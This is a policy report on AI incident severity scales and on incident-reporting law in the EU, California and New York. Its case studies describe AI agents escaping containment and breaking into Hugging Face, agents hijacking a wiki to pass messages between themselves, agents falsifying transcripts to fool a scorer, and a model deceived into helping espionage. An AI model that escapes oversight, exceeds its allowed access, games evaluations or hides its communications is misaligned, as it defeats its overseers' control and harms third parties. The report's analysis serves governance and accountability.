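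### Scales from cybersecurity and nuclear power

The US government's Cyber Incident Severity Schema, which the White House published in 2016, has six levels. Officials judge how likely an incident is to affect public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence.

| Level | Test |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unconfirmed or inconsequential |
| 1 | Unlikely to affect any of these interests |
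| 2 | May affect them |
| 3 | Likely to have a demonstrable effect |
| 4 | Likely to have a significant effect |
| 5 | Imminent threat to large-scale critical infrastructure, stable government or American lives |

An incident at level 3 or above counts as significant and normally leads federal agencies to coordinate their response. The schema covers both actual and potential harm, so officials can rate an incident by its likely effects before they occur. The rating does not depend on whether AI was involved, which makes the schema useful in the first hours, when responders often do not know the cause.

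The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which dates from 1990, has seven levels, plus a level 0 for events of no safety significance. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

Assessors using INES rate an event on three criteria: its effect on people and the environment, the loss of control over radioactive material inside a plant, and the loss of "defence in depth", the layers of safeguards that prevent an accident. The highest of the three results becomes the event's rating. An event that harms nobody can therefore rate as high as level 3 if almost no safeguards were left. A 1989 fire at the Vandellós nuclear power station in Spain received level 3, although it released no radioactive material.

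Failed safeguards alone can justify a rating of at most Level 3, and the limit is lower where even a complete failure could not have done much damage. For example, an incident involving a hospital's small radioactive source cannot be rated as high as one at a reactor merely because every safeguard failed.

Countries rate events that happen on their own territory, which creates the same conflict of interest as developers rating their own models. Early ratings can also be badly wrong. Japan first rated the March 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, then raised it to 5 and, a month after the accident, to 7.

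### Rating the same events

The ratings below are the author's own, based on the public evidence. The first column gives the highest level each incident reaches in any of the tracker's categories, using Gomez and colleagues' general descriptions of the five levels. The last column adapts the INES test for lost safeguards to the safeguards around an AI system, on a scale from 0 to 3. Nuclear authorities do not use INES this way.

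| Event | Actual harm (1–5) | Escalation criteria | US cyber schema (0–5) | Lost safeguards (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 3 | Escalate | 2 | 3 |
| Visa applications | 1 | Discard | 0 | 1 |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | 4 | Escalate | 3 | 2 |
| FAA outage | 3, but not an AI incident | Discard | 3 | Not applicable |
| NSA outage | 2, with an arguable AI role | Probably discard | 2 | Not applicable |
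| Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple outages | 2, with no AI role shown | Discard on present evidence | 2 | Not applicable |

Severity ratings differ most for the attack on Hugging Face. The company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, a substantial harm, but it recovered and its customers lost little. The attack rates only 2 on the US schema because it might have affected the economy or public confidence but probably did not.

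The same attack gets the maximum rating for lost safeguards. OpenAI had switched off the models' refusals, the isolation had failed twice, and nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face's own defences stopped the intrusion only after the agents had obtained credentials for its production databases.

Whether the attack meets an immediate trigger depends on how strictly "confirmed ability" is read. OpenAI could stop its agents once it tried, but for more than a week it did not know they were inside another company, and it found another version of the model still running on 29 July. Those facts are enough to escalate under a strict reading. Under a looser one, the attack would escalate only if the agents had harmed people in two countries, and would otherwise be an alert.

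The visa applications score low throughout. Staff processed none of them, and the model did not compromise any system. The score in the last column is low because a few incomplete forms could have done only limited damage, although the safeguards failed for months, which might suggest a 2 or 3.

The espionage campaign did more harm than the Hugging Face attack but involved a smaller loss of safeguards. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, while organisations cannot recover secrets that a foreign state has read. Gomez and colleagues also rate the campaign at level 4, citing damage to critical infrastructure in several countries. That reason is weaker because Anthropic has not named the organisations that the hackers got into. The rating of 3 on the US schema similarly depends on some of them having mattered to American national security. The safeguards rating is 2 because the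 hackers deceived Claude about the purpose of its work but Anthropic's monitoring eventually found them.

The FAA outage shows why a scale's scope matters as much as its levels. On the US schema, the outage ranks above the Hugging Face attack because halting flights across the United States demonstrably affected the economy. The AI scales exclude the outage because a router caused it. Both results are right for their purposes, since the government had to respond whatever the cause, while an AI regulator could have done nothing useful.

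The NSA outage is harder to classify. Under the first criterion, assessors who have little confidence about AI's role in a case keep it open and look for more evidence. They would probably discard this case eventually, since AI's only known role was to find a flaw that the NSA then patched.

### Adding up severity

A harmless error and a fatal crash each add one to a simple count of incidents. In a severity-weighted count, each incident adds a weight set by its severity level, so the total for a month with *n* incidents is *S* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ.

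Abraham and colleagues tried this on 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2014 and 2025.

| Level | Weight | Incidents | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2. Minor | 3 | 39 | 117 |
| 3. Substantial | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 4. Severe | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 75 | 180 |

The number of incidents per month was flat over the period. The weighted total rose slightly, which might mean incidents were becoming more serious, but the rise was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.078).

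The ratings themselves are a bigger problem. None of the 75 incidents is rated "severe", even though they include the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Abraham and colleagues suspect that the field they used, which comes from a set of national security ratings, reflects an incident's effect on society or regulation more than physical injury. Rating just those two crashes "severe" would raise the total from 180 to roughly 275, so the trend is not reliable enough to guide policy.

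The choice of weights can also reverse a comparison, for example between a company with ten level-2 incidents in a year and one with a single level-5 incident.

| Weights for levels 1 to 5 | Ten level-2 incidents | One level-5 incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

The weights set how many minor incidents equal one catastrophe. If the number is two and a half, as in the first set, the company with the minor incidents looks four times as bad as the other, but if it is a thousand, as in the second, the other company looks a hundred times as bad. Statistics cannot settle the number because choosing it is a judgement about what matters.

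Weights that rise by powers of ten are closer to how most people would compare a catastrophe with a nuisance, and they match the spacing of INES. However, they let one event dominate the total for years, so a steady increase in minor incidents would hardly show. Anyone who publishes a weighted total should state the weights and the number of incidents at each level. They should also include a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. For self-driving cars in California, incidents per million miles appeared to be falling, but the trend was not statistically significant.

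### Harm done and danger revealed

The strongest argument for rating harm and danger separately is that one can change without the other. In the case of Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, Anthropic's later experiments revealed a greater danger but no new harm. With a single rating, assessors would have had to either raise the level even though nobody else had been harmed, or leave it unchanged and ignore an important discovery. They could have avoided this by raising a separate danger rating and leaving the harm rating unchanged.

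Older scales sometimes merged actual and potential harm. In a classification that the AI Incident Database still displays, "critical" harm includes cases in which many people "were or were almost killed". A reader who sees only the label cannot tell whether anybody died. CSET later separated harm that occurred from harm that may occur, and the OECD makes a similar distinction between incidents and hazards.

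Critics can reasonably object that potential harm is speculative, because an assessor can imagine almost any fault leading to a catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues issued an alert for the coding agent partly because similar behaviour "could reach severity 4–5 if scaled across agentic systems". The same is true of most AI agent errors. If assessors accept this reasoning, every incident will look dangerous and the rating will be useless.

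The Moltbook case is much less speculative. The exposed tokens gave access to agents' accounts, and some of those accounts had permission to use financial services. An assessor only had to imagine an intruder with worse intentions than the researchers, not a new ability or a larger system.

INES provides one way to tie the rating to evidence of this kind. Its assessors consider which safeguards failed, which remained and how much harm the plant could have done, and they cap the result. For an AI incident, assessors could consider what access the system actually had, which safeguards it got past, and whether the system repeats the behaviour when staff recreate the situation. They should also state how confident they are in a danger rating, because the first evidence is often wrong.

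Using two ratings would not remove the conflict of interest. Developers hold most of the evidence about safeguards, and a developer that investigates thoroughly may receive a higher severity rating than one that doesn't investigate. Anthropic would have received a lower rating for the Mythos 5 case if it had stopped its inquiry in July. An outside body with access to the records could correct for this, but a public database could not. Two ratings are still better than one, as long as they are not added together.

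### Harms without a single event

Every scale for individual incidents has trouble with harm that builds up across many people. MIT warns that its tracker does not capture such diffuse harms. In the stress tests, Gomez and colleagues found their severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm. The Grok images and the harm to chatbot users each reached level 3 in several categories, but the criteria have no way to combine categories. Assessors also could not raise the level to account for especially vulnerable victims, although nearly 10% of the recovered Grok content depicted minors in sexual activities. MIT's newer categories help with both cases but do not provide a way to add up small harms.

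Incident databases also give little idea of the scale of harm. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were 4 million harmful conversations, but they found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025. Only six concerned an individual person, and the others were safety tests or general reports, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association.

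Escalation rules fail differently here. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It reports suicidal planning or intent separately, at about 0.15%, although Gomez and colleagues include it in the 0.07%. Because ChatGPT has users around the world, an ongoing problem like this would meet the criterion on spread every week. Governments would then either stay on alert permanently or start ignoring the alerts.

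Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring instead. A regulator or developer measures the usual rate of a harm, sets a range around it, and treats a departure from that range as the incident. Banks already handle fraud this way, since some fraud occurs every day and only an unusual increase calls for escalation. The Bank of England similarly requires financial firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

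Suppose a regulator takes OpenAI's rate of 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania as the baseline and requires a report when the rate stays above 0.09% for two weeks in a row. If a model update pushes the rate to 0.10% for that long, it becomes a reportable incident even though nobody can identify a specific victim. Such monitoring might catch changes like the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

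A sudden rise is also better evidence than the baseline that ChatGPT is causing harm. Many of the 560,000 people would have shown the same signs without using a chatbot, and OpenAI's figure does not separate them from people whom ChatGPT made worse. If the rate jumps just after an update and falls when the company withdraws it, the model is a much more likely explanation.

A regulator would need one limit for the rate and another for the total. If the number of users doubled and the rate stayed at 0.07%, more than a million people a week would show these signs without triggering a rate limit. In Mengesha and colleagues' example, conversations likewise became safer on average while the number of harmful ones grew. The regulator would also have to review the baseline regularly, because a harm that grows slowly can otherwise come to be treated as normal.

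Companies would first have to measure the same thing, which they don't do now. OpenAI reports that 0.07% of weekly users show certain signs of distress. Researchers at Anthropic studied 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", such as encouraging a distorted view of reality. They found severe forms in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and mild forms in about 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Moderate and severe forms became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. OpenAI's rate looks similar to Anthropic's rate for severe forms, but OpenAI counts people, Anthropic counts conversations, and the two rates concern different problems.

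These were also one-off studies, whereas monitoring needs regular measurements. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, argue that even imperfect working definitions would be useful now. Until there are agreed definitions, each company is in effect deciding for itself how much of this harm is acceptable.

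## The European Union's duty to report serious incidents

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, requires some companies to report a "serious incident" to the authorities. A high rating on a severity scale does not create this duty. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm that occurred, so a failure that reveals great danger but does little damage can fall outside the definition. The attack on Hugging Face is a borderline case.

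### Two duties to report

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) in the member state where the incident happened. High-risk systems are ones whose mistakes can badly affect people, such as tools for hiring, credit scoring or running the power supply. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* defines "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer in that time, the deployer takes on the provider's duties.

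Article 55(1)(c) of the Act applies to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a large scale. These companies must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

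One event can trigger both duties. Suppose a software company builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model, and a bias in the model leads the tool to reject applicants from one ethnic group at hundreds of employers. The software company would report to a national authority, and once the model's developer knew, it would probably have to report to the AI Office.

### What makes an incident serious

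Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm. The Act does not define "incident" or set a threshold for "serious", and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that industry had widely criticized the vague wording. The Commission's draft guidance is more specific.

| Harm listed in the Act | The Commission's draft interpretation |
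|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to someone's health | Includes life-threatening illness, a stay in hospital, and psychological illness that stops a person from functioning day to day |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Irreversible if, for example, essential records are lost for good or a key substation would take years to replace |
| Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Only infringements that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale |
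| Serious harm to property or the environment | For property, damage that leaves it unusable for its purpose and costs more than 5% of the purchase price, with allowance for permanence and knock-on effects |

Like the OECD's test, the infrastructure test misses most contained incidents because they are reversible. The Commission's examples widen the test slightly. A hospital network that is back online after two days could still meet it if patient records were corrupted beyond repair. When a provider cannot yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible, the Commission still wants an initial report.

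The Commission interprets "directly or indirectly" to cover harm that probably would not have happened in the same form without the AI system's fault. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result, the system has indirectly harmed the patient. The Commission would exclude harm from wholly unexpected uses, but not from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Using a coding agent for hacking is foreseeable by now, so the espionage campaign of 2025 would probably meet this requirement. It might still not qualify as a serious incident, because the theft of secrets does not clearly belong to any of the four kinds of harm.

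The deadline is shorter for serious incidents that also count as a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in at least two member states besides the one where it originated or where the company responsible is based. A breach also counts if the same operator commits it in at least three member states at once. If an Irish company's hiring tool illegally screened out applicants in Spain and Poland, the company would have two days to report it instead of 15. The breach must also be a serious incident in its own right, so geographic spread alone never creates a duty to report. The EU rule is stricter on this point than the escalation criteria of Gomez and colleagues.

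### The deadlines

Unlike Article 73, Article 55 sets no deadlines in days. For general-purpose models, the deadlines come from the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission accepts as a way for companies to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed it. The Code's terms below follow the summary in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

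| Type of harm or report | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
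| Serious harm to health | 15 days | 15 days |
| Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Updates | A complete report must follow an incomplete one, with no fixed date | Every 4 weeks until the incident is resolved |
| Final report | No fixed date | Within 60 days of resolution |

The deadlines in Article 73 are outer limits. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely, and it may send an incomplete report first. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system caused the death.

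The time limits start on the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident, so a company that never notices an incident has no deadline for reporting it. The Code partly counteracts this by requiring companies to collect relevant information continuously, even before an incident occurs, and to keep their records for at least five years.

A cyber incident can also trigger reports under other EU laws. Under NIS2, the Union's cybersecurity directive, essential and important businesses must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Financial firms must report major computer failures under DORA, and the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to report many personal data breaches. After an attack by an AI agent, the victim would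 normally make these reports, while the agent's developer would make any report due under the AI Act. To limit duplication, Article 73 requires many providers that already have an equivalent reporting duty to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft applies this exception to AI systems that manage electricity, gas, water and road traffic. If that interpretation stands, the two-day deadline for disrupted infrastructure will rarely apply to the AI systems that run the infrastructure.

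### The guidance and templates

The Commission's guidance on Article 73 still appears to be a draft. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) came out on 26 September, with a consultation open until 7 November. The draft has gaps, including lists that end in an ellipsis where further examples should go, and its interpretations could change. It expressly leaves Article 55 to other documents.

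The draft form for high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act*, has separate fields for the date when someone detected the incident and the date when the company realised that it had to report it. An authority would obviously ask about a long interval between the two. The form also covers how many users the incident affected, which other laws the company has reported it under and, in the final version, the root causes. A company can close a case as "non-reportable" if it explains why. This makes early reporting less risky, since a provider can file on a suspicion and withdraw the report later.

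The Commission published a separate template for general-purpose models in November 2025. An initial report has to cover the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence that it was involved, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. Later reports add a root-cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. They also add related patterns from the company's monitoring, which can include near misses. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to the law firm's summary, the form lacks a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

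### What applies now

In the summer of 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, part of a package of changes to digital law called the Digital Omnibus. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) calls this the first major amendment to the Act. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems but kept the other changes due on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that one postponed duty, the assessment some deployers must make of a system's effect on fundamental rights, now applies from 2 December 2027.

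It is less clear whether Article 73 applies yet. It was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and it is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk requirements. But a duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems has little practical effect while most of the rules for those systems are on hold. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the rules for general-purpose models, the transparency rules and the banned practices, but does not mention Article 73. For now, probably only the Article 55 duty has much force.

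Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to demand information and documents from providers of general-purpose models, get access to the models to evaluate them, and require corrective measures. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million.

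Commentators disagree about whether the Commission can take a model off the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the most it can do is impose fines. The Act itself allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model and to fine a provider that refuses, though a very rich company could decide to pay the fine rather than comply.

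The AI Office also has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and the national authorities.

### The Hugging Face attack under the definition

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three weeks before the AI Office gained these powers. The duty to report already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet fine a company for ignoring it. Whether the duty covered the attack depends first on the harm it caused.

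Nobody died or fell ill. It is less clear whether Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure, because the EU includes some digital infrastructure in that category and many AI developers rely on the platform. But the disruption was clearly reversible, and Hugging Face recovered.

Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and the agents read some records of search queries and five customer datasets. If that data identified people, someone may have infringed an obligation that protects their rights. The Commission's draft would still require significant, large-scale interference, and its examples are systems that discriminate against whole groups. Opening a few datasets because they seemed relevant to a hacking test falls far short of that standard.

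Serious harm to property is the best fit of the four, but it is arguable. Hugging Face could not safely use the compromised machines until it had rebuilt them, and the attack had knock-on effects, since the company advised all its users to replace their access tokens. On the other side, the damage was temporary, and neither company has published its cost. The 5% threshold is little help here, because it suits a damaged car better than a private code repository, which has no purchase price. (The OECD's incident monitor has classified the same attack in two ways. One entry labels it harm to property, while the AI-written text of another, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), treats it as disruption.)

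The case is much simpler under the Code of Practice. Agents running on OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack and took control of another company's production machines, which is a serious cybersecurity breach by any ordinary definition. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so it had until 25 July to file an initial report.

The Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and it is not clear that a voluntary code can add a fifth kind of harm to a law. The Commission's draft refers to separate guidelines on how it applies "serious incident" to general-purpose models, and the Commission may well regard the Code's list as a fair interpretation of the Act. A company that had not signed the Code could more easily dispute that interpretation.

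### Whether the Act covers tests at all

A serious incident may fall outside the duty if it began during research, testing or development before the company put the model on the market, because Article 2(8) exempts those activities. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank CEP, Küsters concludes that the attack was probably not reportable for this reason. The model was unreleased, the test was internal, and in his reading the duties in Article 55 apply only to models on the market. He considers the gap structural, because companies carry out the most demanding tests of a model's abilities before they release it.

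In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue instead that OpenAI did have to report this attack, but that future incidents of the same kind may not be reportable.

About one in twenty of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that this model was available in Europe and that OpenAI therefore had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. If OpenAI had run the test with the research model alone, the agents could have done just as much damage, but the main ground for requiring a report would not have applied. An unreleased Anthropic model broke into a company's application during a test in 2026, and on a strict reading of the exemption, Anthropic had no duty to report it.

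There are two arguments that the Act also covers unreleased models. One is that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that has escaped onto a stranger's server is in the real world. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, not accidental escapes, which weakens the argument.

The other argument comes from the Commission, which told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. This reading would close the gap if courts accepted it, though it stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" a good deal. The Commission intends to judge each incident separately, which Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain its interpretation, and thinks legislators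 would have to update the Act if the exemption turned out to be broad. Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for agents that escape.

The Hugging Face attack was probably reportable, because a released model took part and the Code covers cyberattacks. But a released model's involvement is an unreliable basis for a reporting duty, since it depends on which models a company happens to include in a test.

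### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the attack on Hugging Face but had not reported another incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September 2026. Independent security researchers had made the unreported incident public the week before. In May, OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and the researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

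Reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed a filing in early September. Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI had not reported the takeover. Both accounts seem to rest on the same remarks, in which Regnier warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must describe precisely what a company will do.

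The contradiction matters because the two versions suggest that OpenAI interprets its duty in opposite ways. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads it fairly narrowly, so that only an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack counts. If OpenAI did report the wiki incident, it went further than the law clearly required. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, checked the wiki incident against the four kinds of harm and found it did not obviously fit any of them. Nobody was hurt, no infrastructure failed, and a neglected website filling up with messages does not seem to be serious harm to property. Hennis suggests that a narrow reading would have looked bad just after OpenAI had promised to disclose more.

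Regnier would not say when the report on the wiki had arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". Reuters had found that the company's leaders knew of the incident weeks before they disclosed it. It is also unclear which deadline would have applied, because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage. The incident therefore does not clearly fit any row of the Code's timetable, even though it showed that agents could communicate through a public website for two months without anybody stopping them.

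Outside researchers discovered both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents. A reporting duty that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident could not have led to either being discovered sooner.

### How the Commission has responded

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request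 and then impose a fine.

In October, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. According to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Uuk writes that the Commission wanted to know by November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

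On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A case on those grounds would test how far the research exemption extends, but it could end without a decision on which incidents the companies had to report.

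### What happens after a report

Under Article 73, the provider investigates its own incident. It must assess the risk and take corrective action without delay, and cooperate with the authorities. It must inform them before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The Commission's draft applies this to software updates, changes to log files and the disabling of monitoring tools. The rule should not slow an emergency response much, because the provider does not have to wait for permission.

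The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and it must immediately notify the Commission of the incident whether or not it has acted. If the incident involves fundamental rights, it also informs the bodies that protect those rights. When a report concerns a general-purpose model, the AI Office can ask questions or run its own evaluation, but it is not required to act.

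Neither duty leads automatically to an independent investigation. The AI Office receives the developer's own root-cause analysis. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in normal service. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify those claims.

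The Act also doesn't set up a routine way to share what authorities learn from incident reports. Suppose a faulty credit-scoring system in Germany rejects thousands of applicants because of a mistake that other developers could easily repeat. The German authority would tell the Commission, but Article 73 does not require either of them to warn a developer in Portugal. The draft guidance covers the Commission's own role after a report in a single unfinished line, which mentions informing other authorities and an "Alert System". The AI Board, in which the member states coordinate their work on the Act, may review how incident reporting is going but need not. EU law did not require any of the published accounts of the attack on Hugging Face.

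## Reporting laws in California and New York

California and New York have each passed a law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Both laws define the term identically, and in most cases an event qualifies only if someone died or was injured. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and California officials said it fell below the state's threshold.

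### Who California's law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

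Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the state can fine only the large ones for failing to do so. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring a case.

Outsiders can't easily tell which companies the law covers, since developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found that, as of 26 January, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers, and only OpenAI was known to be a large frontier developer. The list has probably grown since, because developers have trained bigger models.

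Unlike the EU's law, California's SB 53 does not exempt research and testing from incident reporting. It requires the state's reporting form to include whether an incident involved a developer's internal use of a model. OpenAI's research model was therefore not exempt merely because OpenAI had never released it.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any one of four descriptions:

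1. Somebody gets into, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

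The second and fourth descriptions depend on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Under that definition, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy or damage more than $1 billion worth of property. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

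"Property" includes intangible property, so stolen data could count, but a fall in a company's share price does not. The law also excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form and from lawful activity by the federal government.

Only the fourth description can apply before any harm has occurred. If a criminal group copies a frontier model's weights and the developer finds out the next day, the first description doesn't require the developer to report the theft until somebody is hurt. The theft itself could immediately trigger escalation under Gomez and colleagues' criteria.

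SB 53 contains a second, slightly wider definition, which helps decide which employees get whistleblower protection. Under this definition, interference with a model's weights also counts if it damages property. The legislature evidently considered property damage under $1 billion worth including here, but left it out of the reporting duty.

### Reporting to the Office of Emergency Services

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

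The report is short and gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office is required to review only those from developers.

The law requires the office to review each developer's report, but not to investigate the incident, order changes or warn other companies. The office and the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security.

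The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public will instead get some information from an annual summary of anonymised and combined incidents, which the office has to send to the legislature and the governor. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. The summary covers critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed, so the Hugging Face attack may not appear in it. Readers might often be able to guess which company was responsible for an anonymised incident, because so few companies are known to be covered.

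Confidentiality can keep unfixed flaws from becoming public, and companies may write more frankly when competitors and the press can't read their reports. But it also means that outsiders can't check whether a developer reported an event or how the office classified it.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold. Comparing the attack with each of the four descriptions shows why.

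| Description | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interference with a model's weights | Agents took control of machines in OpenAI's research network | No known theft of weights, and nobody died or was injured |
| 2. Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, by agents that evaded control | Nothing close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
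| 3. Loss of control | OpenAI did not know for more than a week where its agents were | Nobody died or was injured |
| 4. Deceiving the developer | Some agents falsified transcripts and tried to fool the scorer | Arguable whether they deceived OpenAI to defeat its controls, and whether this showed a higher catastrophic risk |

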